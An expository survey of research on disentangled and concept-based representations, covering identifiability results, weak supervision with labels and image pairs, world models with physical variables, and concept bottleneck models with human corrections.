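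Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization*, assumed instead that each factor depends on only a few earlier factors or actions. In their example, a person steers a robot near a tree and a ball, and the factors are the three objects' horizontal positions. The steering directly affects only the robot. The robot can bump into the tree, and the ball can bounce off both. Including each object's dependence on its own previous position, this gives seven arrows of influence. Replacing the positions of the tree and the robot with their sum and difference raises the number to nine, because the steering affects both new variables and each generally depends on the previous values of both. A penalty on the number of arrows will therefore favour the original positions.

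Lachapelle and colleagues proved that favouring a sparse graph of influences recovers the factors up to order and scale, provided that the true graph meets a certain criterion and the factors respond to the past in sufficiently varied ways. Sparsity doesn't help if everything influences everything else, because mixing the factors then adds no arrows to the graph. In a simple bell-curve model with fixed variances, the responses aren't varied enough if the ball's expected position is always one metre ahead of the robot's. They tested their method only on simulated data.

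### Factors with separate effects

Gresele and colleagues took the other route and restricted $f$. When someone changes a factor $s_i$ slightly, each pixel changes a little, and the list of these changes, $\partial f/\partial s_i$, is a direction in the space of possible pictures. Enlarging a shape changes pixels along its edge, while brightening it mainly changes pixels inside. These lists barely overlap, so the two directions are almost at right angles. Independent mechanism analysis assumes that the directions for different factors are exactly at right angles everywhere. It measures departures from this with

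$$c(f,s)=\sum_i \log\left\|\frac{\partial f}{\partial s_i}(s)\right\|-\log|J_f(s)|,$$

where $|J_f|$ is the volume of the box, possibly slanted, that has these directions as its sides. The measure is 0 for right angles. For two directions that meet at 45 degrees, it is about 0.35.

The motivation is the idea that separate causal mechanisms are not adjusted to one another. At the cocktail party, nobody positioned the speakers to suit each other or the microphones. Random directions in a space with many dimensions are also nearly at right angles to each other, which makes the assumption more plausible for pictures with thousands of pixels.

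Gresele and colleagues proved that this excludes some well-known false solutions. Among these, Darmois solutions have a positive score whenever the observed variables are dependent. In 1,000 simulated mixtures of two factors, every learned Darmois solution scored clearly above zero. But other false solutions may remain. Buchholz and colleagues proved that conformal functions, which preserve all angles, are fully identifiable under mild conditions on the factors. For functions that only keep the factors' directions at right angles, they proved the weaker result that any gradual deformation of the true solution into a false one must change it near the ends of the factors' ranges.

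Buchholz and colleagues showed that requiring $f$ to preserve volume is too weak a restriction, and compared such functions to the stirring of an incompressible fluid. Requiring $f$ to preserve lengths as well as angles is too strong when the data have as many dimensions as there are factors. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) shows that $f$ can then only rotate, reflect and shift the factors, which makes the problem linear again.

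The right-angle assumption can fail to single out one set of variables. If dots form a round bell-curve cloud, their horizontal and vertical positions are independent and have effects at right angles. The same is true of their distance from the centre and their direction from it. Both pairs meet the assumptions, yet each variable in one pair mixes both variables in the other.

### Disentanglement "without compromises"

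*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (June 2026) makes a much stronger claim about right angles. It treats them as part of the definition of a concept, allows the factors to be dependent, and presents its results as a challenge to the view that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible.

The paper acknowledges that right angles alone are not enough. It gives the example of a ball on a field, whose position can be described by horizontal and vertical coordinates or by distance and direction. The paper therefore also assumes that the factors have limited ranges and that every combination of their values can occur. These assumptions favour horizontal and vertical coordinates on a rectangular field, because any horizontal position can occur with any vertical one, while the greatest distances from the centre occur only towards the corners.

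The proof also assumes, though the abstract doesn't mention it, that varying several factors together reveals nothing that varying them one at a time would not. Suppose two models meet all the assumptions and fit the same data. At each point, a rotation or reflection $R$ relates the directions of one model's factors to those of the other's. The possible factor values fill a box in both models, and the function between the boxes must map edges to edges. Along an edge, $R$ can only reorder or flip the axes, so it can't change gradually and must be constant along all the edges that meet at a corner. The extra assumption extends this from the edges to all directions at the corner, and a strong smoothness condition extends it to the whole box. The models must then agree up to reordering and rescaling.

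Without the extra assumption, $R$ could still vary inside the box. The paper justifies the assumption by arguing that an effect belonging only to a group of factors would be a mechanism without a factor of its own. That is reasonable as a definition, but it's hard to see how anyone could check it for a collection of photographs.

The result doesn't contradict the theorem of Locatello and colleagues, which allows arbitrary generators. In the example of size and brightness, the alternative generator $\hat G$ used rotated variables to produce the same pictures. Suppose the true effects are at right angles and a unit of size changes the picture three times as much as a unit of brightness. The effects of the rotated variables then meet at about 37 degrees, so the new assumption excludes $\hat G$. If the true effects were equally strong, the rotated ones would also be at right angles. The paper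 excludes this case separately by allowing at most one bell-curve factor in its theorem for independent factors. These assumptions are the kind of inductive bias that Locatello and colleagues said was necessary.

Its main experiments used normalizing flows, invertible networks that turn a simple distribution into that of the data. On simulated data that satisfied the assumptions, flows trained with a penalty on departures from right angles often recovered the factors almost perfectly, even when the factors depended on each other. Flows without the penalty consistently failed. The paper also removed a source of right angles from the β-VAE by replacing its separate bell curves with a more flexible distribution, and the average DCI disentanglement score fell from 0.53 to 0.18 on 3D Shapes and from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites. This is good evidence that the bias toward right angles helps, but a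 score of 0.19 on such simple pictures is far from separating the factors.

Real data may also lack the necessary combinations. Temperature and altitude can vary separately, since someone can heat a room on a mountain, but outdoor weather readings may include no hot places at high altitude. The paper responds that its assumption concerns which combinations are possible, not which ones a finite data set contains, but a model can learn only from the data set.

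### Language models as mixtures of concepts

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, applied similar reasoning to language models. They assume that hidden, discrete concepts, such as tense or topic, generate both a text $x$ and the token (a word or piece of a word) that follows it. A language model computes an internal state $f(x)$ and uses it to predict that token. Their theorem states that

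$$f(x)\approx A\,\big[\log p(z_1|x);\,\dots;\,\log p(z_\ell|x)\big]+b,$$

where $p(z_i|x)$, the posterior, gives the probability of each value of concept $i$ given the text. If a text makes the past tense 90% likely and the present tense 10% likely, the entries for tense are −0.11 and −2.30. The matrix $A$ mixes them with the entries for all the other concepts.

The theorem assumes that the model predicts optimally and that three other conditions hold. The model's vectors for different tokens must vary in enough directions, which is easy to satisfy with a large vocabulary. The text must leave almost no uncertainty about the concepts, which fails for an ambiguous sentence such as "I saw her duck". The probabilities of the concepts must also be nearly the same whichever token comes next. Liu and colleagues defend this last condition by arguing that a token usually involves few concepts and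 each concept involves many tokens.

Even if the approximation holds, nobody knows $A$, and many combinations of matrices and concept values produce the same internal states. The problem is worse when there are more concepts than coordinates. Liu and colleagues therefore also assume that only a few concepts are active in any text. They train an autoencoder to reconstruct the internal states from estimated log-probabilities, with a penalty for having many active concepts. The penalty applies to an approximate exponential of the estimates, because a log-probability of 0 means that a concept is certainly present. Sparsity makes the solution unique under certain conditions, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that practical problems often violate these conditions and that several sparse solutions may fit equally well.

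To check the features, they used 27 counterfactual pairs of texts, each pair differing in one concept, and trained classifiers to estimate the concepts' log-probabilities. The best version of their method had average correlations of roughly 0.70 to 0.80 with these estimates, compared with 0.60 to 0.70 for sparse autoencoders. It also tended to do better on 113 classification tasks with few training examples, but those differences were not statistically significant. The evidence so far suggests a modest improvement over sparse autoencoders, and comparing the features with named concepts still required labelled examples.

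### Variables without names

Liu and colleagues define concepts as hidden variables whose values people can interpret, but their theorem never uses this property, so it would also hold for hidden variables that nobody could recognise. The other guarantees have the same limit, because they concern factors that satisfy certain statistical or geometric conditions, and people don't choose their concepts by those conditions.

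Suppose a meeting appears in pictures of a calendar as a dark bar, slightly blurred at the ends. People often describe a meeting by its start time and duration. Changing the start time while keeping the duration fixed shifts both ends of the bar, while increasing the duration moves only the right end. Because both changes move the right end, their effects are at 45 degrees to each other, which violates the right-angle assumption. Start time and end time satisfy it, as do midpoint and duration. The 2026 result would select start and end if the meetings combine every start time in one range with every end time in another, or midpoint and duration if those combine freely instead.

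Both answers would be correct, but their variables would have no names, and their order and scale would be arbitrary. To get the duration from a model that had found start and end times, a person would first have to work out what the two variables were, then convert them to hours and subtract the start from the end.

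## How many labels or comparisons are enough?

Labels can supply the name and scale that the calendar model lacked. If someone writes down the duration of some of the meetings in hours, a network can learn a variable for duration in hours from the start. The impossibility theorem doesn't apply, because it concerns learners trained only on pictures, without the values of the factors. But labelling takes work, so it matters how few labels are enough.

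In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) wanted to choose models using a small, measured number of labels instead of by eye. They trained about 52,000 models on dSprites, 3D Shapes, Cars3D (drawings of cars) and SmallNORB (photographs of toys), with labels for 100 or 1,000 pictures. A hundred pictures are 0.01% of dSprites, 0.02% of 3D Shapes, 0.4% of SmallNORB and 0.5% of Cars3D.

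The correct labels came with the data sets. Locatello and colleagues also degraded them in three ways to imitate someone labelling in a hurry. Binned labels had at most five values per factor, so the 32 horizontal positions in dSprites were reduced to five. Each value in the noisy labels had a 10% chance of being random. Partial labels covered only two randomly chosen factors.

### Choosing a model with labels

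The simplest plan is to train many models without labels and then use the labels to choose one. For each method and set of labels, Locatello and colleagues trained 36 models, one for each combination of six penalty strengths and six random seeds. They ranked the models by their scores on the few labelled pictures and checked whether this ranking agreed with the one from 10,000 labelled pictures.

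With 100 labels, the mutual information gap and the DCI disentanglement score both ranked the models well. A third score, SAP, did worse. It involves training a classifier to predict each factor from each coordinate, and 100 examples can't cover the 183 types of car in Cars3D. Binning the labels made SAP more reliable and didn't harm the other two scores. Noise in the labels made little difference. Labels for only two factors gave a less accurate but still useful ranking, so Locatello and colleagues recommend labelling many factors roughly rather than a few precisely.

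This solves the earlier study's problem of picking out the good runs. It needs fewer labels but more computing time, since it requires training 36 models to keep one. It also doesn't improve any of the models, so even the best of the 36 may still mix factors.

### Training on the labels

The labels can also enter the training objective. The model then maximises

$$\text{ELBO} \;-\; \beta R_u \;-\; \gamma_{\sup} R_s,$$

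where the ELBO is the ordinary VAE objective, $R_u$ is a penalty that needs no labels, such as total correlation, and $R_s$ measures disagreement with the labels:

$$R_s = -\sum_{i=1}^{d}\Big[z_i\log\sigma(r_i)+(1-z_i)\log\big(1-\sigma(r_i)\big)\Big].$$

Here $z_i$ is the label for factor $i$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $r_i$ is the encoder's mean for coordinate $i$. The function $\sigma(r)=1/(1+e^{-r})$ maps that mean into the same range. The first two terms use all the pictures, but $R_s$ uses only the labelled ones.

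In dSprites, for example, the fifth of the six sizes has the label 0.8. The size term is smallest, at 0.50, when $\sigma(r)$ is also 0.8 ($r$ = 1.39). It rises to 0.69 if $\sigma(r)$ is 0.5 and to 1.33 if it is 0.2. The formula pairs coordinate $i$ with factor $i$, so the designer decides before training which coordinate will be "size" and which end of it will mean "large". Coordinates beyond the first $d$ get no labels.

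Locatello and colleagues used 90 of every 100 labels for training and kept 10 for choosing among the trained models. In each trial, they picked a data set and a disentanglement score at random and checked which method did best. With 100 exact labels, a method that trained on them did best in 70.5% of trials, compared with 64.8% for binned labels and 67.5% for noisy ones.

Training on the labels has a smaller advantage over using them to choose among unsupervised models when the choice is made with a good measure, such as the mutual information gap. Against that measure, training on 100 exact labels won between 54% and 65% of comparisons, depending on the method. With 1,000 labels it won about 75%, because extra labels improve training but do little for a ranking that is already good. With 100 partial labels, training and choosing tied overall, and choosing with the mutual information gap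 beat training for all four methods. Someone who can label only two factors may therefore do better to use the labels only for choosing a model.

On SmallNORB, an encoder trained only on labelled pictures did worse than models that also learned to reconstruct unlabelled ones. A few labels seem to work because the VAE has already learned much of the structure without them, and the labels only have to align that structure with the named concepts.

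The formula for $R_s$ also assumes that the label values are ordered. Locatello and colleagues tested how much this matters by scrambling the order, so that the smallest size might get the label 0.6 and the largest 0.2. Scrambled labels still distinguish all six sizes, and the disentanglement scores don't depend on order. Yet models trained with 100 scrambled labels did better in only 30% to 40% of comparisons with models chosen using the mutual information gap computed from correct labels. Much of the benefit of training on labels therefore comes from their order. Squares, ellipses and hearts have no natural order, so a few labels should help less with a factor like shape.

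The noisy labels in this study were also easier to handle than many human mistakes, because random errors tend to cancel out. If labellers consistently judged bright shapes to be larger than they are, the size variable would partly encode brightness, and more labels from the same people wouldn't fix this.

### Pairs of pictures

People often find it easier to say that two things are alike than to measure either one. Sometimes no human judgement is needed, because neighbouring video frames already form similar pairs. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, studied what a model can learn from these pairs when it doesn't know which factors changed.

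They assume that some process draws factors $z$ and produces the first picture from them. For the second picture, it keeps a random subset $S$ of the factors and redraws the other $k$ from the same distributions. The learner sees both pictures but not $S$. If every pair differs in exactly one factor, the learner can rule out the rotated versions of size and brightness much as SlowVAE does, because changing only the size would change both rotated variables.

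Their theorem generalises this. It assumes that the factors are independent and continuous, that the function from factors to pictures is smooth and has a smooth inverse, and that the learner knows $k$, which is the same for every pair. The shared subsets must also vary enough. If $S$ and $S'$ are the subsets for two randomly chosen pairs, then

$$P\big(S\cap S'=\{i\}\big)>0\quad\text{for every factor } i.$$

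With unlimited pairs, in every model that satisfies these assumptions and exactly reproduces the distribution of pairs, each learned variable is an invertible function of a single factor, $\hat z_j = h_j(z_{\pi(j)})$, where $\pi$ is an unknown reordering of the factors.

The first step of the proof covers pairs that share the same subset of factors. Some learned variables must stay fixed across each of these pairs and the others must change, which separates the shared factors from the rest as two groups. Other subsets give other groupings, and the condition above guarantees that the overlaps isolate every factor. If the factors are size, colour, horizontal position and vertical position, and every pair shares either size and colour or the two positions, then no two subsets overlap in size alone, and the model could still mix size with colour.

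### The Ada-GVAE algorithm

In practice nobody knows $k$, and it may differ from pair to pair. Locatello and colleagues therefore designed the Ada-GVAE, which guesses the shared coordinates afresh for each pair:

1. The encoder computes a bell curve for every coordinate of both pictures, $x_1$ and $x_2$.
2. For each coordinate, the algorithm computes the divergence between the two curves, $\delta_i=\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\hat z_i|x_1)\,\|\,q(\hat z_i|x_2)\big)$.
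3. It sets a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest divergence, $\tau=\tfrac12(\max_i\delta_i+\min_i\delta_i)$.
4. It treats every coordinate with $\delta_i<\tau$ as shared, and replaces its two curves with a single curve that has their average mean and average variance. It leaves the other coordinates alone.
5. The decoder redraws both pictures from the resulting codes, and training maximises the β-VAE objective summed over the pair.

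Suppose a code has three coordinates, all with a spread of 0.1, and their means differ between the pictures by 0.02, 0.04 and 1. The divergences are 0.02, 0.08 and 50, which puts the threshold at about 25. The algorithm averages the first two coordinates and keeps the third. If the encoder had split the change across all three, averaging would have erased part of it, and the decoder would have redrawn the pictures less accurately. So training rewards encoders that confine each change to as few coordinates as possible.

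The threshold is a rule of thumb that can give the wrong number of changes even when the encoder is disentangled, although Locatello and colleagues remark that it is always right in that case. If the second coordinate had really changed by 0.5, its divergence would be 12.5, and the algorithm would still average it. The divergence grows with the square of the change, so a large change in one factor can hide a moderate change in another. The rule also assumes that at least one factor stayed the same.

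They compared 6,000 models that learned from pairs with 9,000 unsupervised ones. They used the four data sets from the few-label study and MPI3D, a set of images of a real robot arm. The table gives median scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the case where the number of changed factors varied at random. It compares the Ada-GVAE with whichever of six unsupervised methods had the highest median.

| Data set | DCI disentanglement, best unsupervised | DCI disentanglement, Ada-GVAE | Information gap, best unsupervised | Information gap, Ada-GVAE |
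|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Cars3D | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| dSprites | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| MPI3D | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| SmallNORB | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

Compared with no supervision, pairs come close to solving 3D Shapes and help considerably on Cars3D and dSprites, though a score of 0.48 on dSprites still means that many coordinates mix factors. Pairs hardly help on SmallNORB, and they improve only one of the two scores on the robot arm.

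The Ada-GVAE also needs no labels for choosing a model. Models with lower reconstruction error on the pairs tended to be more disentangled, which was not true of β-VAEs. This is probably because the averaging step makes it hard for an entangled code to reconstruct both pictures well.

The algorithm worked best when only one factor changed and became more like an ordinary β-VAE as more factors changed. Labeling which factor had changed generally helped if it was the only one. But when other factors had also changed, the label was incomplete, and an older method that relied on it did worse than the Ada-GVAE, which was given no such label.

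These results don't show that a few pairs are enough. The theorem assumes unlimited pairs, and in the experiments each model trained for 300,000 steps on batches of 64, so it could see about 19 million pairs. That may be acceptable for video, where pairs are very easy to collect, but it would be impractical if people had to assemble them by hand. Locatello and colleagues also created the pairs artificially, by redrawing factors that vary independently, and correlated factors cause further problems.

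### What each kind of comparison guarantees

A person who pairs examples can say what each pair has in common. For instance, it is easier to collect photographs of different people wearing the same glasses than to invent a label for every style of glasses. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, worked out what such information guarantees. They split disentanglement into two properties, consistency and restrictiveness. A size variable is consistent if the drawn shape stays the same size whenever the variable is fixed, even if other variables change. It is restrictive if changing it alone changes only the shape's size.

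For consistency, let $g$ be the decoder and let $e^*_1$ measure the true size in a picture. Draw a value $z_1$ for the size variable, and then draw the remaining variables twice, as $z_{\text{rest}}$ and $z'_{\text{rest}}$. Consistency requires

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|e^*_1\big(g(z_1,z_{\text{rest}})\big)-e^*_1\big(g(z_1,z'_{\text{rest}})\big)\big\|^2=0.$$

For restrictiveness, we instead keep the remaining variables fixed and draw $z_1$ twice, and every factor other than size must stay the same. $z_1$ disentangles size if it has both properties.

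Shu and colleagues proved what follows when a model exactly reproduces the distribution of the pictures together with the extra information:

| What people supply | Example | Guarantee for the size variable |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for one factor | "The size is 0.8" | Consistency |
| Pairs that share the factor | Two shapes of equal size | Consistency |
| Pairs that share everything else | Two shapes that differ only in size | Restrictiveness |
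| Ranked pairs | "The left shape is larger" | Consistency |

Perfect size labels don't guarantee a restrictive size variable. Suppose the shapes have a size between 0 and 1 and a hue anywhere on a colour wheel, and all hues are equally likely at every size. A model could take size from $z_1$ and set the hue to $z_2 + 360°\times z_1$, wrapping around the wheel after 360°. If $z_2$ is spread evenly over the wheel, the hues are still spread evenly at every size, so the model produces exactly the right pictures and size labels. A person could safely read the size from $z_1$, but changing $z_1$ to reset the size would also change the hue.

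Supervision for every factor removes the problem. If each factor depends only on its own variable, then changing the size variable can't affect the colour, so consistency for all factors implies restrictiveness for all of them. Partial information can also be combined. Pairs that differ in size and colour, together with pairs that differ in colour and shape, guarantee a restrictive colour variable, because colour is the only factor that differs in both kinds of pair.

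To test this, Shu and colleagues trained generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to produce pictures that a second network can't tell from real ones. On five data sets, supervision for every factor gave consistently high mutual information gaps. But in 864 models of 3D Shapes with supervision aimed at only one property of one factor, consistency and restrictiveness were strongly correlated. The supervision doesn't guarantee this correlation, so it must come from the networks' inductive biases. Shu and colleagues suspect that the correlation led earlier researchers to believe that labelling a factor is enough to disentangle it. Labelling may usually be enough, but among the models from the earlier unsupervised studies they found one that was consistent for object colour without being restrictive, and another that was restrictive without being consistent.

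### Attaching names

A person who ranks a pair by saying "larger" also names the factor being compared. The unannotated pairs used by the Ada-GVAE leave the order, direction and scale of the variables undetermined, so they don't provide names for them.

If the separation were perfect, very few labels would be enough. Two pictures that a person knows to differ only in size would identify the size variable, because no other variable would change. Saying which shape is larger would show whether the variable rises or falls with size across the whole range, since a continuous invertible function of one variable either always increases or always decreases. Finding the exact scale would take a few more labels, such as one example of each of the six sizes in dSprites.

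Ordinary labelled pictures would work almost as well. If a person labels eight pictures with different sizes, the size variable will put them in the right order or exactly the reverse. An unrelated variable has about a 1 in 20,000 chance (2/8!) of doing the same. With nine unrelated variables, the risk of mistaking one of them for the size variable is only about 0.04%.

Real codes are messier, as the scores above show, and a variable that mixes size with position may order a handful of pictures almost correctly. A hundred labels is a more realistic guide. In the few-label study by Locatello and colleagues, that was enough to compute the mutual information gap reliably, which involves finding the coordinate most informative about each factor. Naming a mixed variable only identifies the factor it mostly follows, and the variable remains mixed.

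### Beyond single objects on plain backgrounds

The figure of 100 labels comes from pictures that each show one object, with factors that vary independently. Tiwari, Finzel and Schwalbe (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning*, tried a harder case with CLEVR, a set of 70,000 computer-drawn scenes with up to ten objects each. Their SlotVAE gives each object its own code, called a slot, with separate parts for shape, colour, size, material and position. Training matches the slots to the labelled objects and penalises wrong values, much as $R_s$ does. The table shows the percentage of values that were correct when different shares of the scenes were labelled.

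| Labelled scenes | Size | Material | Shape | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 (1%) | 88.1 | 83.6 | 71.4 | 21.8 |
| 3,500 (5%) | 96.1 | 90.4 | 80.8 | 44.5 |
| 10,500 (15%) | 97.4 | 94.1 | 84.1 | 78.7 |
| 70,000 (100%) | 98.8 | 96.8 | 93.1 | 91.4 |

How many labels are enough therefore depends on the concept. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the poor results for colour to its varied appearance. The number of possible values probably matters too, since CLEVR has eight colours but only two sizes and two materials. Guessing at random would get 12.5% of the colours right and 50% of the sizes.

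Errors also add up when a task needs several concepts at once. If the errors are independent, the SlotVAE gets all four properties of an object right 11% of the time with 700 labelled scenes and 61% with 10,500. Tiwari and colleagues passed its output to a program that searches for logical rules. The program could learn "contains a yellow sphere" with 1% of the labels, but it needed 75% of them, or 52,500 scenes, to learn "a blue sphere in front of a yellow cube". At that scale, people start to look for cheaper labels, such as the machine-made ones used for text.

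Tiwari and colleagues also tested the SlotVAE on photographs of skin lesions, with the diagnosis, the patient's age and the body part as concepts. With 1% of the labels, it got 65.7% of diagnoses right. On a second data set, not used in training, it distinguished malignant from benign lesions with 74.7% accuracy, compared with 69.5% for DINOv2, a large pretrained image model. They take this as evidence that 1% of the labels can produce robust concepts.

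That conclusion looks too strong. About two thirds of the photographs in the first data set show ordinary moles, so a model that always answered "mole" would do about as well on diagnosis. Rules for malignancy learned from the SlotVAE's output reached an F1 score of at most 0.16, where 1 means finding every malignant lesion with no false alarms. Accuracy on the second data set fell to 64.0% when the share of labels rose to 15%, which would be surprising if the model had already learned to recognize malignancy.

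Another way to save effort is to accept imprecise labels. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation Learning*, did this for world models, which predict what a camera will see next. They wanted some of the latent variables to represent physical quantities, such as the position of a cart or the angle of a pole. Sensors like GPS often give an interval instead of an exact value, so the training data labelled these quantities only with intervals, each 5% or 10% as wide as the quantity's full range. On a 10-metre track, a 10% interval is 1 metre wide, and its centre may be up to half a metre from the true position.

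Training pulls each physical variable towards the average of 50 samples from its range. A second part of the model predicts how the variables change, using equations of motion whose form is known but whose parameters, such as the mass of the pole, are not. In the best version, one network compresses the picture and another converts the compressed code into physical quantities. This version's encoding error rose from 0.03 with exact labels to 0.06 with 10% ranges on Donkey Car, a small racing car, and from 0.03 to 0.12 on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft.

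Mao and colleagues describe this error as the distance from the average of the samples, so it doesn't directly show how close the variables came to the truth. The parameters provide better evidence. The model recovered their true values with small errors on Lunar Lander and on Cart Pole, a simulated cart that balances a pole, but nobody knows the true values for Donkey Car.

The labels were imprecise, but there were many of them. Each of the 60,000 recordings had at least 50 steps, and every step had a range for each quantity, giving at least 3 million labelled moments. The errors were also random and centred on the truth, so they cancel out when averaged. On the 10-metre track, a single label is typically off by about 29 centimetres, but the average over 100 similar moments is off by only about 3 centimetres. Averaging does not remove a constant error. A GPS receiver that always read half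 a metre too far east would shift the variable by half a metre, however long it ran.

Known relations between quantities can replace some labels. Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, recommend combining exact labels, ranges and unlabelled data, and using physics to fill the gaps. In a small test on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, they labelled only positions and angles, and estimated velocities from how these changed between frames. Adding the estimates made predictions more accurate over short and long periods. Velocity is a favourable case because its definition gives a formula for computing it from positions. There is no such formula for deriving the label "malignant" from a photograph's other labels.

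## How is a network made to predict through named concepts?

Training a variable on labels gives it a name, but doesn't make the network use that variable. A model could contain an accurate variable for bone spurs and still grade a knee X-ray by something else in the picture. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, prevented this by resizing one layer of a network to have exactly one unit per concept, training each unit to predict its concept, and computing the answer from those units alone. This layer is called a concept bottleneck. Some systems for recognising faces and animals already predicted from named attributes in 2009, but networks that went straight from pixels to answers soon became more accurate, and people came to see named concepts as a handicap.

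A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The first, $g$, turns an input $x$ into $k$ predicted concept values, $\hat c = g(x)$. The second, $f$, turns those values into a predicted answer, $\hat y = f(\hat c)$. Each training example needs the correct answer $y$ and a label for every concept, but the finished model needs only the input. One loss, $L_C$, measures how far the predicted concepts are from their labels, and another, $L_Y$, measures how far the predicted answer is from the correct one.

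Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts. An independent bottleneck trains $g$ to predict the concept labels and, separately, trains $f$ to predict the answer from the true labels. A sequential bottleneck trains $g$ first and then trains $f$ on the predictions of $g$. A joint bottleneck trains both at once by minimising

$$\sum_i\Big[L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\,y_i\big)+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{k}L_{C}\big(g_j(x_i),\,c_{ij}\big)\Big],$$

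where $\lambda$ sets the importance of the concepts. As $\lambda$ approaches 0, the joint model becomes an ordinary network with no pressure to represent them.

The choice matters when $g$ makes systematic mistakes. Suppose it rates bone spurs at 1 whenever a radiologist would say 2. In a sequential or joint model, $f$ can learn to compensate by treating a 1 as a 2. An independent model can't do this, so it will underestimate how severe the disease is. But if a radiologist later corrects the value to 2, the independent model's prediction will adjust properly, while the others may overestimate the severity.

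### Knee X-rays and birds

The knee data consisted of 36,369 examples with ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, calcification and narrowing of the joint space. The task was to predict a grade of arthritis from 0 to 3. The bird data, CUB, consisted of 11,788 photographs covering 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The table gives root-mean-square errors for the knees and percentages of wrong answers for the birds. The standard network had no concept units, so Koh and colleagues measured its concept errors with linear probes.

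| Model | Knee grade | Knee concepts | Bird species | Bird attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

In these 2020 results, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on knees. On birds it lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points with joint training and by more than 6 otherwise. The probes recovered the concepts less accurately than the bottlenecks predicted them, so training on the concepts works better than probing for them when the desired concepts are known in advance. Knees are a favourable case, though, because radiologists use these same concepts to assign the grade.

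The sequential model also needed only about a quarter of the knee data to match the standard network. Koh and colleagues analysed a simple linear model that may help to explain this. It has $d$ input values and $k$ concepts, with noise of variance $\sigma_C^2$ in the concepts and $\sigma_Y^2$ in the answer. With enough data, the avoidable error of an independent bottleneck, as a fraction of the standard model's, is at most

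$$1-\Big(1-\frac{k}{d}\Big)\,\frac{\sigma_Y^2}{\sigma_C^2+\sigma_Y^2}.$$

With 10 concepts, 1,000 input values and four times as much noise in the answer as in the concepts, this is 0.21. With four times as much noise in the concepts as in the answer, it is 0.80. The bottleneck has an advantage because $f$ has only $k$ weights to learn from the noisy answers. But the analysis assumes that the input affects the answer only through the listed concepts, which is the best possible case for a bottleneck.

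Bottleneck models were also more accurate when backgrounds were misleading. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of scenery for training, then shuffled the scenery for testing. The standard network's error rate in identifying species was 62.7%, compared with 48.2% for the joint bottleneck. Many species share each attribute, so the training pictures show it against many backgrounds, and a concept unit is less likely to rely on any of them.

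### Correcting a concept by hand

In a concept intervention, a person replaces a predicted concept value and the model recomputes its answer. This doesn't work in a network that predicts the concepts and the answer side by side, because changing its concept predictions has no effect on its answer, though such a network made the fewest errors in identifying bird species (16.2%).

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, built a small bottleneck that uses six concepts to distinguish Le Conte's sparrows from Savannah sparrows. Each concept has a value from −1 (absent) to 1 (present). The model multiplies each value by a fixed weight and adds the results to get a total, $t$. The probability of a Savannah sparrow is then $1/(1+e^{-t})$. In the following example, with invented numbers, the photograph shows a Savannah sparrow,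 but the model has missed the stripes on its chest.

| Concept | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped chest | −0.6 | 1.2 | −0.72 |
| White throat | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.56 |
| Crested head | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Warm-coloured eyebrow | 0.5 | −0.9 | −0.45 |
| Warm-coloured chest | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.33 |
| Plain sides | 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.12 |

The total is −0.20, which gives the Savannah sparrow a probability of 45%, so the model predicts "Le Conte's". A birdwatcher who can see the stripes clicks on "striped chest", and the program sets its value to 1. That concept's contribution rises to 1.20 and the total to 1.72, which raises the probability to 85% and changes the prediction to "Savannah". The other five values stay the same, because the model computes them from the photograph.

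A concept doesn't have to cause the answer to help a network predict it. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which often accompanies arthritis. Making a knee swell would not cause arthritis, but telling a model that a knee is swollen can still help it grade the knee for arthritis more accurately.

They simulated an expert by replacing predicted values with the radiologists' labels, starting with the concepts whose correction had helped most on separate data. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error in the knee grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model was slightly worse than the others without corrections, but it did best once all ten values were correct. One joint model, trained with a $\lambda$ of only 0.01, became slightly less accurate when the true concept values replaced its predictions, because its units matched the concepts poorly.

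Good accuracy doesn't guarantee that corrections will work. When Koh and colleagues replaced the three-layer network $f$ with a single linear layer, accuracy before corrections stayed about the same, but corrections helped less. The researchers couldn't explain why.

Corrections helped with birds too, but this is weaker evidence. The original attribute labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with the majority label for each species. If most crows were labeled as having black wings, every crow was given that label. A full set of "correct" attributes therefore almost identifies the species, so we would expect supplying some of them to help.

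Bogani and colleagues tested whether people benefit in practice. They randomly assigned 705 participants to different kinds of support. Each person either classified ten sparrows or judged whether ten emails were legitimate or fraudulent. The model classified eight of the ten correctly. The table gives the participants' accuracy.

| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
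| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and adjustable concepts | 83% | 83% |

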